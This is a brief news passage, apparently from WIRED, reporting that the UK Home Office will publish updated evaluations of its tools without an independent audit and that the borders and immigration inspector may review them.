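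The Home Office has committed to publishing updated evaluations, but has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration may provide an outside check. The inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but the inspector's office told WIRED that it couldn't confirm which topics it was considering.
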